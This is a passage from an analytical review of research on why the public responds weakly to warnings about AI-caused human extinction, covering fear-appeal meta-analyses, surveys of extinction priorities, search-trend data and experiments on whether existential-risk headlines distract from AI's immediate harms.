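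A later project tested an earlier step, whether writing about death makes people think about death at all. In *Registered Replication Report*, Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025) gathered data from 3,447 students at 22 laboratories in 11 countries. Participants wrote about their own death or about dental pain and then did a word task. In one version they filled in missing letters, so that "COFF _ _" could become "coffee" or "coffin". Out of six words that could refer to death, people who had written about death produced on average 0.17 more than the others, or about one extra word for every six people.

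Thoughts of death also came to mind more easily immediately after the writing task than after reading an article about a renovated hotel. This counts against the idea that people begin by suppressing such thoughts. Rife and colleagues suggested that reminders may bring death to mind without making people defend their worldview, or that the usual writing task is too weak to trigger a defence. They ran the study during the COVID-19 pandemic, when all participants may already have been thinking about death.

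These results remove much of the support for the first barrier. Trippenbach and colleagues do not mention Many Labs 4 when they set out the theory. They cite a 2024 study by Landgraf and colleagues in which reminders of death in an advertising context made people resist change, but one study is weak evidence against the combined results of dozens of laboratories.

The theory also would not predict that people reject extinction warnings, even if it were correct. According to the theory, reminders of death make people cling to what they already believe. Someone who has long distrusted technology companies should therefore distrust them more after such a reminder, and be more open to a warning about what they are building. The experiments also ask people to imagine their own bodies dying, while someone who reads that humanity might end may think of a film or of nothing in particular.

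Trippenbach and colleagues cite research on cancer care showing that people dislike talking about death, even with relatives they trust. This finding doesn't depend on terror management theory, but it is weaker than the claim that most people will actively dismiss a message that mentions death.

Two of the paper's own examples fit badly with the first barrier, people's avoidance of thoughts about death. The paper lists *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, among the films that mobilised the public. It attributes the film's success to the fact that many viewers remembered the Second World War and everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima. If that is right, the barrier is unfamiliarity rather than death, since the film was full of death. The paper also describes intense public interest in the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots, though those stories are about death too.

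### Fear with and without a remedy

Research on health campaigns offers a better-tested reason why frightening messages might fail. *Appeal to fear in health care* summarises three defensive reactions to alarming messages that the psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach identified in 1953. Some people stop paying attention, some turn against the speaker and reject the arguments, and some avoid the subject by forgetting the message or playing down the threat.

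In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model of how people respond to frightening warnings. In this model, a person first judges how serious the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or remote, they ignore the message. If it seems serious and close, they then judge whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy).

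People who think they can do something useful about a danger try to control it. For example, a smoker who fears cancer and believes he can quit will try to quit. If he is equally frightened but has failed to quit six times, he may try to control his fear instead, by turning off the television, telling himself that his grandfather smoked until he was 90, or deciding that the health ministry exaggerates. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy*, a trial of warnings about excessive drinking, calls these responses danger control and fear control.

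Witte's model fits extinction warnings well. A woman who believes that superintelligence could kill everyone by 2030 can easily email her representative, so her self-efficacy is high. But if she doubts that one email will affect a company in another country, her response efficacy is low, and the model predicts that she will try to stop feeling afraid, perhaps by dismissing the warning as an attempt to sell books.

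In *Appealing to Fear*, Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015) tested this prediction, and many others about frightening messages, by pooling 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Every study compared a group that received a frightening message with a group that received a less frightening one, a neutral one or none. Tannenbaum and colleagues averaged the outcomes (attitudes, intentions and behaviour) into a single figure for each sample.

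The average effect was 0.29 standard deviations in the direction that the message recommended. Put another way, about 61 percent of people who saw the frightening message would score above the average person in the comparison group. Some kinds of message did better than others:

| Type of message | Average effect | 95% interval | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| All frightening messages | 0.29 | 0.22 to 0.35 | 248 |
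| Includes a statement about efficacy | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 | 92 |
| Includes no such statement | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 | 154 |
| Recommends doing something once | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 | 82 |
| Recommends doing something repeatedly | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 | 166 |
| Uses the word "death", effect measured the same day | 0.16 | 0.04 to 0.27 | 70 |
| Does not use the word "death", effect measured the same day | 0.34 | 0.25 to 0.44 | 124 |
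| Very frightening compared with moderately frightening | −0.05 | −0.34 to 0.24 | 21 |

Frightening messages had about twice the effect, on average, when they also told people that they could act or that the action would work. Messages without such a statement still worked on average. Tannenbaum and colleagues therefore rejected the strong version of the model, in which a threat without a remedy backfires, and accepted a weaker version in which it persuades less. They found no type of message, action or audience for which frightening messages reliably did harm.

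The two rows about death come closest in this research to directly testing the first barrier. Messages that mentioned death still had a positive effect on the same day, so mentioning it did not make people reject them, though the estimate was about half as large as for messages that didn't. The two intervals overlap slightly, so Tannenbaum and colleagues treated the difference as unproven. It could also come from the topics, since a message that mentions death may be about cancer and one that doesn't may be about flossing.

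The last row shows that making a moderately frightening message more frightening neither helped nor hurt in the 21 samples that allowed the comparison. This gives little support to writers who hope a more terrible description of extinction will move people, or to critics who expect it to drive them away.

An average effect can hide experiments in which frightening messages failed. The collection includes a 1966 experiment by Leventhal and Watts in which 52 smokers responded 1.57 standard deviations worse to the frightening version, even though the message included an efficacy statement. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes a more recent case, in which Nyhan and colleagues showed people pictures of sick children to encourage vaccination, but the pictures strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism.

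Researchers still disagree about fear appeals. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* reports that critics such as Kok and colleagues say frightening messages trigger defensive reactions and work only in rare cases. Tannenbaum and colleagues noted that a 2013 meta-analysis by Peters, Ruiter and Kok had found negative effects.

Researchers disagree partly about which outcomes show that a frightening message works. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found larger effects on attitudes than on intentions to get vaccinated. Only one of the 54 measured whether people got vaccinated, and there the frightening version of a flipchart about tetanus made no difference. An extinction warning that changed attitudes might also leave behaviour unchanged.

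It is uncertain how well these findings apply to warnings about AI. Participants' average age was below 23, and most messages concerned health. Only 13 of the 248 samples dealt with the environment or society, and those had an average effect of 0.24. The comparison between studies with and without an efficacy statement was not randomized, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

People may know a remedy even when a warning has no efficacy statement. A driver who sees a frightening film about car crashes already knows how to fasten a seat belt, even if the film doesn't mention it. Readers of an extinction warning have no such knowledge, so 0.21 may overstate the effect of a warning that proposes no remedy.

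Experiments are also poor at detecting avoidance, because participants who would have scrolled past a message at home read it to the end. Only 71 of the 248 samples included a measure of how afraid people felt.

Still, the findings give campaigners practical advice that is easy to follow. A warning should include an action that readers believe would help, and it is better to ask for it once than every week. Supporters of the July 2026 employees' letter did much of this when they circulated a template email to representatives, but they could not easily supply evidence that such emails change policy.

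### Exponential growth

The second barrier is what psychologists call exponential growth bias. Something grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every period, as money does under compound interest. People tend to imagine that it grows by the same amount each period, so their estimates are far too low. Trippenbach and colleagues cite experiments by Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) and Schonger and Sele (2021), and report that the bias affects even highly educated people who know about it.

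An invented example shows how big the error can be. Suppose that an AI system can complete tasks that take a skilled person one hour, and that the length of task it can complete doubles every six months. After *t* years it can complete tasks of 2^(2*t*) hours. Someone who watches for one year sees the length rise from one hour to four, concludes that it grows by three hours a year, and expects 1 + 3*t* hours.

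| Years from now | Actual task length (hours) | Expected task length (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 | 7 |
| 3 | 64 | 10 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 16 |

After five years the observer expects a system that can do two days' work, but the actual system can do about six months' work. By his method, reaching that point would take 341 years. Few people would be quite so wrong, but a person with a milder form of the bias would still think he had decades to prepare when he had only a few years.

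The bias could therefore make a warning seem less urgent, but it does not explain why someone would reject a warning that never mentions growth, such as the 2023 extinction statement.

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that readers find messages such as *AI 2027* unrealistic because they have no intuition for exponential growth. In that 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. But the scenario describes what happens, so readers don't need to work out the curve themselves. A reader who finds the events implausible may be doubting a premise, for instance that AI research can keep accelerating when chips and electricity are scarce.

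That doubt can be reasonable, because exponential growth usually stops, as when bacteria run out of food or an epidemic runs out of people to infect. Calling people biased because they expect AI progress to level off assumes that it won't, which is the question in dispute. It is fair to accuse people of the bias only if they accept the growth rate and then miscalculate the result. A writer can prevent that error by stating the result, "six months' work within five years", instead of the rate, "doubling every six months".

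### Distance from one's own life

For the third barrier, Trippenbach and colleagues rely on the self-reference effect, the finding that people remember information better when they have related it to themselves. In a typical experiment, participants answer a question about each adjective in a list, such as whether it describes them or whether it is printed in capital letters. They later recall more of the words they were asked to relate to themselves.

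This does not show that people won't engage with an unfamiliar danger. Someone may remember an extinction warning for years without worrying about it, or worry about a news story after forgetting its details. A small 1965 experiment by Powell, which Tannenbaum and colleagues included in their collection, is more relevant. It compared threats to the listener, to his family and to the nation. The threat to the family changed attitudes in the intended direction by 0.84 standard deviations and the threat to the nation by 0.01, but the threat to the listener changed them in the opposite direction by 0.52. Each figure comes from fewer than 30 men, so chance could account for much of the pattern.

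Research on psychological distance fits the third barrier better than research on memory does. An event is psychologically distant when it seems far off in time or space, likely to happen only to other people, or unlikely to happen at all. People think of distant events in abstract terms and of close ones in concrete detail. Extinction by AI seems distant to most people in most of these ways, although by definition it would not happen only to others. Jacob Coxon's phrase "by the end of the decade" makes extinction seem closer in time but no easier to picture.

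In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the distance by having people write stories about themselves. Their software asks a participant about her life, then uses a language model to write the opening of a story in which some event has affected her. She continues the story, and whenever she pauses the software suggests a few words, which she can accept or ignore. In early trials people objected when the software attributed feelings to them, so the researchers restricted its suggestions to events and physical details.

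Two experiments tested writing software called the As-If Machine, but neither was about AI risk. The first, with 1,007 people, was about public funding for science. One group spent about six minutes using the software to write about a 14-month wait to see a medical specialist, caused in the scenario by cuts to the grants that train specialists. A second group read a story about a girl whom a new therapy had cured of cancer. A third used the software to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity. The second experiment, with 894 people, had the same structure but was about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted card payments, navigation and communications.

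In both experiments, writing the personal story made the risk feel closer than reading a story on the same subject did, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. Compared with writing about something irrelevant, the effects were 0.80 and 0.90. One participant in the satellite study wrote, "It made me realize how big a threat this is to my everyday life."

Opinions about policy changed less reliably. Support for protecting satellites was 0.54 standard deviations higher among people who had written about the attack than among those who had read a story, and 0.67 higher than among those who had written about something else. For science funding, the corresponding differences were 0.16 and 0.10, and the second was too small to distinguish from chance.

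Ashkinaze and colleagues think people had already made up their minds about science funding. News organisations had covered it about 30 times as much as satellite security over the previous two years, and political ideology explained more of people's opinions about it. In the science-funding study, the story affected the opinions of people who knew little about the subject and hardly affected the others. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers also changed their questions between the two experiments, from two items on policy to seven, so the results are not fully comparable. They also measured everything immediately after the writing.

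It is hard to say which of the two subjects AI resembles. By late 2026 the news covered AI constantly, as it had covered science funding, but many people had probably never formed an opinion about loss of control, so a personal story might influence them more on that issue. Participants who disliked AI responded to the software as strongly as those who liked it, which suggests that hostility to AI would not prevent people from imagining its effects.

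This method is harder to apply to extinction, because participants cannot describe their lives after everyone has died the way they can describe a day when their bank cards stop working. They could write about the weeks before extinction, or about living in a town where AI makes all the decisions. Loss of control and human obsolescence therefore suit personal stories better than extinction does.

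Participants' complaints point to two further difficulties. In the satellite study, the most common criticism was that the story was implausible, and one person found it "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Any story about an AI takeover would invite the same reaction. In the science-funding study, about 13 percent of the critical comments came from people who had become absorbed in their own predicament and stopped thinking about policy. A father who imagines losing his job to AI may decide to retrain and never think about what governments should require of AI companies.

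### Testing the barriers on AI warnings

The evidence for the barriers is uneven. Many experiments show that frightening messages persuade people, especially when they come with a remedy. Two experiments show that personal stories make risks feel closer, though only one found a strong effect on opinions. Exponential growth bias seems well established as a forecasting error, but that doesn't show that it makes people reject warnings. The worldview defence that terror management theory predicts has the weakest support.

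None of these experiments used a warning about AI, so applying their findings to extinction warnings requires a guess. The guess is safest for the findings on efficacy, because many of the warnings clearly give people nothing to do. It is riskier for those on closeness, since people may find an AI takeover harder to believe in than a failed satellite.

Some of the missing tests would be simple. To find out whether extinction warnings make people think of their own death, a researcher could ask participants to read one and then see whether they complete "COFF _ _" as "coffin" or "coffee". To test Witte's model, she could write four versions of a warning, varying whether the threat is mild or severe and whether the warning includes a credible action, and offer everyone a real petition at the end. She would also need to let people stop reading at any time and record when they did, because most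 experiments never observe the people who avoid a warning.

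## Why people who accept the risk still rank other problems first

Some people agree that humanity could die out within a century and think this would be terrible, but still want the government to fix the hospitals first. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, which reports five studies, four in the United States and one in China, with 2,147 participants.

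The five studies asked about extinction from any cause, and two of the questionnaires named AI as one example alongside nuclear war, asteroids and engineered pandemics. Four of the studies took place between July 2022 and March 2023, before the 2023 extinction statement, so few participants could have had that warning in mind. All the participants came from online panels, whose members may differ from the general public.

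### Agreeing and ranking

In each of the three surveys, 66 to 70 percent of participants said that extinction within the next hundred years would be bad. Most of the others said it would be neither good nor bad, and 7 to 9 percent said it would be good. In the first American survey, 92 percent thought humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly. Participants in a later one rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much various actors could achieve, and gave governments 5.8 and ordinary citizens 3.0.

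Coleman and colleagues asked 185 Americans whether reducing the risk of extinction "should be the very highest priority of governments and society in general", and 62.7 percent agreed. The median participant thought the world was spending 2 percent of its income on the problem and should spend 11 percent, a larger share than almost any country spends on its armed forces.

In March 2024 a different sample of 251 Americans put eight problems in order of importance, and preventing extinction came sixth.

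| Problem | Average place (1 = most important, 8 = least) |
|---|---|
| Improving healthcare | 2.63 |
| Reducing poverty | 2.84 |
| Improving education | 3.45 |
| Reducing homelessness | 4.18 |
| Improving law and order | 5.05 |
| Reducing the risk of human extinction | 5.32 |
| Improving transport | 5.86 |
| Reducing car crashes | 6.67 |

It is easy to agree that one problem should come first when nobody has mentioned any others. A participant who agreed about extinction might also have agreed about child poverty, but in the ranking, participants had to choose between problems.

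Participants disagreed widely about where to rank extinction. The standard deviation of its rankings was 2.73, the largest of the eight. Answers spread evenly over all eight places would have given about 2.29, so many people must have put extinction near the top or bottom, and fewer in the middle. Its sixth place is therefore not a sign that most people care about extinction a little.

### How likely is likely enough

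The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5 percent, so thinking it very improbable may not explain why people rank it low. The Chinese median was 15 percent, though the difference between the countries could be due to chance. Coleman and colleagues cite a survey of 80 specialists in extinction risks in which the median was 6 percent.

They also asked for the required likelihood, meaning how probable extinction would have to be before preventing it became society's top priority. The median answer was 30 percent in the first American survey, 40 percent in China, and 20 and 22 percent in the comparison groups of two later American experiments. About 71 percent of the Americans in the first survey set a required likelihood above their own estimate of the probability of extinction, so by their own standard it was not likely enough to come first.

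In the same sample, 62.7 percent agreed that preventing extinction should be the very highest priority, and about 71 percent said extinction was not yet probable enough to come first. The two shares add up to 134 percent, so at least a third of the sample must have given both answers.

These figures suggest that stating a P(doom) may achieve little by itself. The typical American participant already shares the median AI researcher's estimate of 5 percent. Adopting Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent would at least double that participant's figure, but it would still be below 30 percent.

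Coleman and colleagues judge the required likelihoods against expected value theory, a standard account of rational choice. Under this theory, a person multiplies the probability of each possible outcome of an action by how good or bad it would be, adds the results, and picks the action with the highest total. A 10 percent chance of saving 1,000 people is worth 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 lives, so it is a better choice than saving one person for certain.

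The median American puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent, which amounts to 400 million expected deaths among the roughly 8 billion people alive. A problem certain to kill a million people a year for the next century would kill 100 million. The two would be equally serious if the chance of extinction were 1.25 percent, a quarter of the median estimate. A required likelihood of 30 percent corresponds to 2.4 billion expected deaths.

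Counting future people lowers the threshold further. If extinction also prevented 80 billion future lives, and each counted as much as a death today, the threshold would be 100 million ÷ 88 billion, or about 0.11 percent.

### Two attempts to change the ranking

If people set priorities by comparing how likely extinction is with how likely it would have to be to become the top priority, then lowering that threshold should move extinction up the list. Coleman and colleagues tested this in January 2023 with 1,000 Americans. Half first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million and said how likely it would have to be to become the top priority. They then answered the same question about a risk that would kill everyone in the world. The other half answered only the second question.

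When people thought about the city first, the median likelihood of extinction they required fell from 20 to 9.5 percent. The share who required a higher likelihood than they themselves estimated fell from 75.1 to 62.7 percent.

Both groups then rated how they would divide limited resources between preventing extinction and each of five everyday problems: healthcare, education, law and order, transport and homelessness. Ratings ran from −3 (strongly favour the everyday problem) to +3 (strongly favour preventing extinction). The group that had thought about the city averaged 0.64 and the other group 0.54, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

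Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities are relatively fixed and depend little on their beliefs about probability. That may be right, but this experiment could hardly have detected a moderate effect. The city question pushed only about 12 percent of people across their own threshold. If each of them had moved a full point towards preventing extinction, the average would have risen by 0.12, which is close to the actual rise.

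In March 2023 Coleman and colleagues spent 10 to 15 minutes teaching some of their 568 American participants to calculate expected harm by estimating a harm's probability and size and multiplying them. In one exercise, preparing for a volcanic eruption was worth the cost because the eruption, though unlikely, could kill thousands. About 85 percent of the trained group solved at least two of the three practice problems. They were then told to use the method in the remaining questions, including those about extinction.

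The required likelihood was almost the same in both groups, at 20 percent with training and 22 percent without. Priorities were also nearly identical, at −0.69 and −0.68. But the training made extinction seem less likely, with a median estimate of 5 percent among trained participants and 12 percent among the others. Participants may have failed to apply the method they learned with volcanoes to extinction, or they may already have been weighing probabilities and stakes in roughly this way.

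The training result gives some support to the idea that priorities are fixed, because the estimates fell by more than half and the priorities did not change. A comparison between the two experiments is evidence against it. The untrained group in March averaged −0.68, favouring the everyday problems, while the corresponding group in January averaged +0.54, favouring the prevention of extinction. That gap is about twelve times the effect of the city question.

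The order of the questions may explain why priorities differed between January and March. In January, participants stated their priorities right after reading about a risk that would certainly kill everyone if it happened, and estimated its probability afterwards. In March they estimated the probability first, which may have reminded them that extinction would probably not happen. The order is only one possible cause, because the two groups were different people questioned at different times. Still, priorities that vary this much from one questionnaire to the next are not very fixed.

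### Objections to the benchmark

Coleman and colleagues use expected value theory as a standard of comparison, without claiming that people reason this way. Several objections to that standard, if correct, would make it reasonable to rank healthcare first.

The theory compares actions, but the participants ranked problems. Suppose a government can spend a sum on hospitals and save 10 million lives over the century, or spend it on preventing extinction and cut the risk from 5 to 4.9 percent. The second option saves 0.001 × 8 billion = 8 million expected lives, so spending on hospitals does more good even though the risk of extinction is enormous. If the same money cut the risk to 4.8 percent, preventing extinction would be the better choice, saving 16 million expected lives. Nobody knows which reduction is more realistic for AI.

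Nearly all the participants believed that the risk could be reduced to some extent, but Coleman and colleagues did not ask how large a reduction they expected. They acknowledge that some people may think the risk can be reduced in theory but doubt that anyone can find the right measures. Others may believe that humanity will eventually die out whatever it does.

A second objection is moral. Many people think a government owes more to patients who are suffering now than to people who might die in a future catastrophe or who have not been born. Coleman and colleagues say they did not examine such views closely, which they call a notable limitation. On some ethical theories extinction is bad only because of the suffering it would cause, so the 80 billion unborn people would not count in the calculation.

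People also differ in how they treat uncertainty. Someone may prefer a clinic that will certainly help to a research programme that will probably achieve nothing, even if the programme has the higher expected value. Other alternatives to maximising expected value favour preventing extinction even more strongly than it does, such as a strict precautionary principle, under which avoiding an irreversible catastrophe comes before any amount of ordinary benefit.

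The probability estimates are unreliable. Coleman and colleagues warn that they may depend heavily on how researchers word the question, and their training session cut the median estimate by more than half. If the 5 percent is little more than a guess, so are the 400 million expected deaths. Anyone who applied this arithmetic to every tiny probability would have to give the whole budget to whoever described the largest disaster. Defenders of the arithmetic reply that 5 percent is not tiny, and that people insure their houses against fires that are much less likely.

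The low ranking of extinction is therefore poor evidence that the public reasons badly. The contradictory answers in the first survey are better evidence, and they suggest that many people had not thought about the question before a researcher asked them.

### Larger numbers, weaker reactions

People's feelings about a disaster do not grow in proportion to the number of victims. Psychologists call this scope insensitivity and have proposed two versions of it. In psychophysical numbing, each additional victim adds to people's concern, but less than the one before. In the "collapse of compassion", total concern falls once the numbers become large, perhaps because people stop imagining individuals and start thinking about statistics. The deaths of 8 billion people would therefore disturb a reader more than the deaths of a thousand under numbing, but could disturb her less under the collapse.

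*Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk* (Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler, 2026) looked for these patterns in brain activity. The study used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks changes in blood flow to show where the brain is more active, to scan 25 people living in the United Kingdom. Each participant read 200 brief headlines based on real events. Each headline gave a number of people, a country and a cause of danger, and two seconds later the word "ALIVE" or "DEAD" appeared. Another 100 items concerned the possible loss of credits in a lottery.

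Brain activity rose in several areas as the number of credits at risk increased. As the number of British lives at risk increased, it did not rise in any area and fell in many, including one that researchers associate with seeing things from another person's point of view. When the people at risk were abroad, activity was low for a single life, higher for 2 to 500 lives and low again above 500.

The brain scans fit the collapse of compassion, but the participants' decisions about money fit numbing. In a separate task they imagined being a minister who could spend up to £100,000 on each of several projects to save people from floods. They gave an average of £13,175 to save one person in the United Kingdom and roughly £76,000, nearly six times as much, to save 10,812 people, which is £7.04 per person. The spending limit may have held down the largest sums, but the amount per person already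 fell steeply between one life and five, where hardly anyone reached the limit.

Other results from the same participants count against a collapse in concern. In three brain areas that respond to other people's pain, the difference between reactions to "DEAD" and "ALIVE" grew with the number of victims. After the scan, participants also rated headlines about more people as more upsetting, so less activity in one part of the brain does not have to mean less concern.

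Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler collected their data in 2019 from a small group of mostly left-leaning young adults, and none of the headlines involved more than tens of thousands of people. Extinction is also a special case because the reader would be among the victims. Participants thought that people care more about events at home mainly because those events might affect them or someone they know, and extinction certainly would.

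Coleman and colleagues included the question about the city to reduce scope insensitivity. They adapted it from research on charity, in which fundraisers ask donors what they would give to one needy person before asking about a group. The question halved the required likelihood, so scope insensitivity probably explains part of why people set it so high. It explains less about the ranking, which hardly changed when people took more account of scale.

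### A finite pool of worry

Another explanation is that people can only worry so much. The psychologist Elke Weber popularized the phrase "finite pool of worry" in the 2000s while trying to explain why climate change frightened so few people. On this view, a family that starts to worry about losing its home will worry less about the climate, even if it has learned nothing new about the climate. In early support for the idea, farmers in Argentina who became more worried about the weather reported less worry about politics, although the political risks had not changed.

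The COVID-19 pandemic allowed a much larger test, because it gave almost everyone a new and urgent worry at the same time. Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same panel of about 1,900 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020, and found little sign that concern about climate change had fallen. A later study, co-written by Weber, found that attention to climate change fell as attention to COVID-19 rose, but people who became more worried about the virus did not become less worried about the climate.

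This evidence suggests that attention is limited and that worry is much less so. Saad (2026) reports a consistent result in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*. Before the November 2026 US midterm elections, Democrats placed greater importance than Republicans on most issues. If everyone had the same fixed amount of concern, one party's voters could not attach more importance to nearly everything. The amount might still differ from person to person, so the idea that concern is fixed is hard to refute with a single poll.

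People can worry about many problems at once, but one problem can move up a ranking only if another moves down. War and inflation can therefore push AI down the list without making anyone less worried about it, and AI can rise when a war ends even if nobody has issued a new warning. The distraction hypothesis is a stronger claim, that extinction warnings reduce concern about immediate harms, and researchers have tested it in randomised experiments.

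### AI's place among public problems

In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, a campaign group that wants the public to demand AI regulation, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for the foundation, report that people ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, among others. The foundation's founder, Sander Volten, said in the press release for its *On the Razor's Edge* that people "actually do care about AI". People can care about AI and still rank other problems higher, as did the nurse who was very worried about AI but put it last.

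AI ranked much higher in a later poll. The research firm Public First questioned more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including the five the Seismic Foundation had covered. Zhang and Johnson report in *AI becomes a top global concern* that just over a third put the development of AI among their top concerns for the next five years. That placed AI ahead of immigration, energy security and rivalry between the great powers. Many respondents said they feared AI taking control, so some of this concern was about more than jobs.

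The two polls differ too much to show that AI rose sharply up the list. Public First asked about the next five years, and a growing technology will rank higher on that question than on one about problems today. It also let people name several concerns, and ten of its countries were not in the earlier survey. Still, a third of a very large sample named AI, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that hardly anyone outside the industry considers it an important problem.

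Concern about AI is much less likely to show up in polls that ask for a single most important problem. In Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026), which covered 107 countries and areas, the top answers were the economy, work, government and safety. AP's *Americans are exceptionally anxious about their political system, new Gallup polling shows* (2026) reported that about a third of Americans named politics and government, and about a third of younger Americans named the economy or the cost of living. A 24-year-old who blames AI because he cannot find his first job might well answer "unemployment", so concern about AI can be recorded under another name.

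Gallup finished those interviews in October 2025, before the Hugging Face break-in and the resignations and open letters of 2026. The United States approached that year's midterm elections during a war with Iran and high inflation. In a September poll by Emerson, voters placed AI regulation, which few candidates had mentioned in earlier elections, directly after immigration and petrol prices, according to UA.News' *War with Iran ranks among key US midterm issues*. An AP-NORC survey shortly before the vote put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI, as EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported. In another AP-NORC poll that autumn, which asked about AI directly, 64 percent of Americans thought it was developing too fast, according to Bull's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

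A low rank can also make AI seem more unusual than it is. UA.News reports that when Pew asked Americans an open question about election issues, government ethics came second to the economy with just 9 percent of voters naming it. With shares that small, a few percentage points can separate the second issue from the tenth.

Climate change, like extinction by AI, is largely a future danger, though it has had decades of campaigning behind it. Its ranking depends heavily on where and how pollsters ask. In October 2026 it came last of 11 issues among American voters, with 29 percent calling it extremely important to their vote, according to UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections*. But GlobeScan's *Climate Change, Conflict, and Poverty Emerge* (2026) reports that in surveys across 33 countries and territories it was in the top group of urgent problems, beside war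 and extreme poverty. People can therefore rank a long-term danger high, but many of GlobeScan's respondents had lived through heatwaves, floods or fires, and no one has yet experienced an AI takeover.

Politicians act on what they think voters care about, which may differ from what voters tell pollsters. In April 2026 Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters in November. Inflation and the cost of living were named by 93 percent, and AI and data centres by 6 percent. If staff still thought so in September, they were underestimating an issue that voters in Emerson's poll placed close behind petrol prices.

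### What people searched for after the 2023 warnings

Trippenbach and colleagues used Google Trends, which tracks how often people search for a phrase, as a rough measure of salience because searches, unlike survey answers, are not prompted by a pollster. The data cover worldwide searches from August 2021 to September 2025.

Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement. Interest grew unevenly over the whole period, from a very low base. The international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 made little difference. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025.

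That August, news broke that the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had killed himself, were suing over his conversations with a chatbot. Searches for "AI suicide" rose sharply, as they had after the earlier deaths of a man in Belgium and of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida. Searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time, and "AI extinction" had a small peak, which Trippenbach and colleagues attribute to the suicide story.

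The comparison suggests that one boy's death made more people look for information about AI, and perhaps about laws to control it, than the extinction statement did. This fits what Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler found about single lives at home. But Google Trends gives only relative figures, with the highest point in a comparison set to 100. If "AI suicide" reached 100 with a million searches, "AI extinction" would sit at 2 with 20,000. A phrase near the bottom of the chart may therefore still have been searched thousands of times.

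The choice of search phrases also matters. Someone who read about the 2023 statement might have searched for "Geoffrey Hinton" or "will AI kill us", and neither would count towards "AI extinction". They might not have searched at all, because the statement was one sentence long and the headlines quoted most of it. A court case gives people more to look up, because it has names, dates and new details every day.

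Trippenbach and colleagues call the data illustrative and say that membership of campaign groups or donations to them would be a better guide to lasting interest. The data also end a year before Jacob Coxon's resignation post. Comparing searches in the weeks after that post with those of May 2023 would show whether an extinction warning can now hold people's attention for longer.

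## Randomised experiments with AI warnings

### The distraction hypothesis

In June 2023, a month after the extinction statement, the journal *Nature* ran an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender similarly urged readers of *Scientific American* that year to focus on the real harm AI does instead of on "end-of-humanity hype". Both articles assume the distraction hypothesis, that warnings about extinction draw attention away from present harms. Critics often add that this distraction benefits technology companies. A firm that sells biased hiring software, for instance, may prefer a debate about superintelligence to one about its product.

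In 2016 Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo warned in *Nature* that misguided fears about AI could send resources in unproductive directions. But there is reason to expect the opposite effect on individual readers. Someone who learns of a new way AI could be dangerous may trust it less in every respect, just as a passenger who hears that an airline skips engine checks will start to doubt its pilots.

### Five headlines and a questionnaire

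To find out which of these happens, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. They randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, each with the article's opening lines, that presented AI as a catastrophic threat. A second read five about harms to society today, a third read five about the benefits of AI, and a control group read none. Because real headlines differ in style and political slant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite existing ones in the style of the *New York Times*.

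The first study, on 1 February 2024, recruited 3,000 Americans. The second, on 21 May, recruited 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons. The third, on 13 June, recruited 4,800 Americans. All participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and nobody could take part twice.

After seeing the headlines, participants rated existential harms, immediate harms and benefits. In the first study, the main question was how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi later realised that this wording mixes two questions, because a person may be sure that AI could help someone make a plague but also sure that nobody will use it that way. So in the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The third study included all three ratings, which they call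 capability, likelihood and impact.

Hoes and Gilardi write about "concern", but strictly speaking their ratings measure beliefs about AI, not how worried people are.

In the third study, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. This held in every group, including the one that had just read about catastrophe. It is unsurprising, because immediate harms have already happened. It is more puzzling that participants thought both kinds of harm would have about the same impact if they occurred. The rating scale may partly explain this, since someone who has given job losses a 9 out of 10 has almost no room to rate losing control of civilization higher.

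The table shows how people who read the existential-risk headlines differed from the control group.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | P value | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | below 0.01 | 0.01 |
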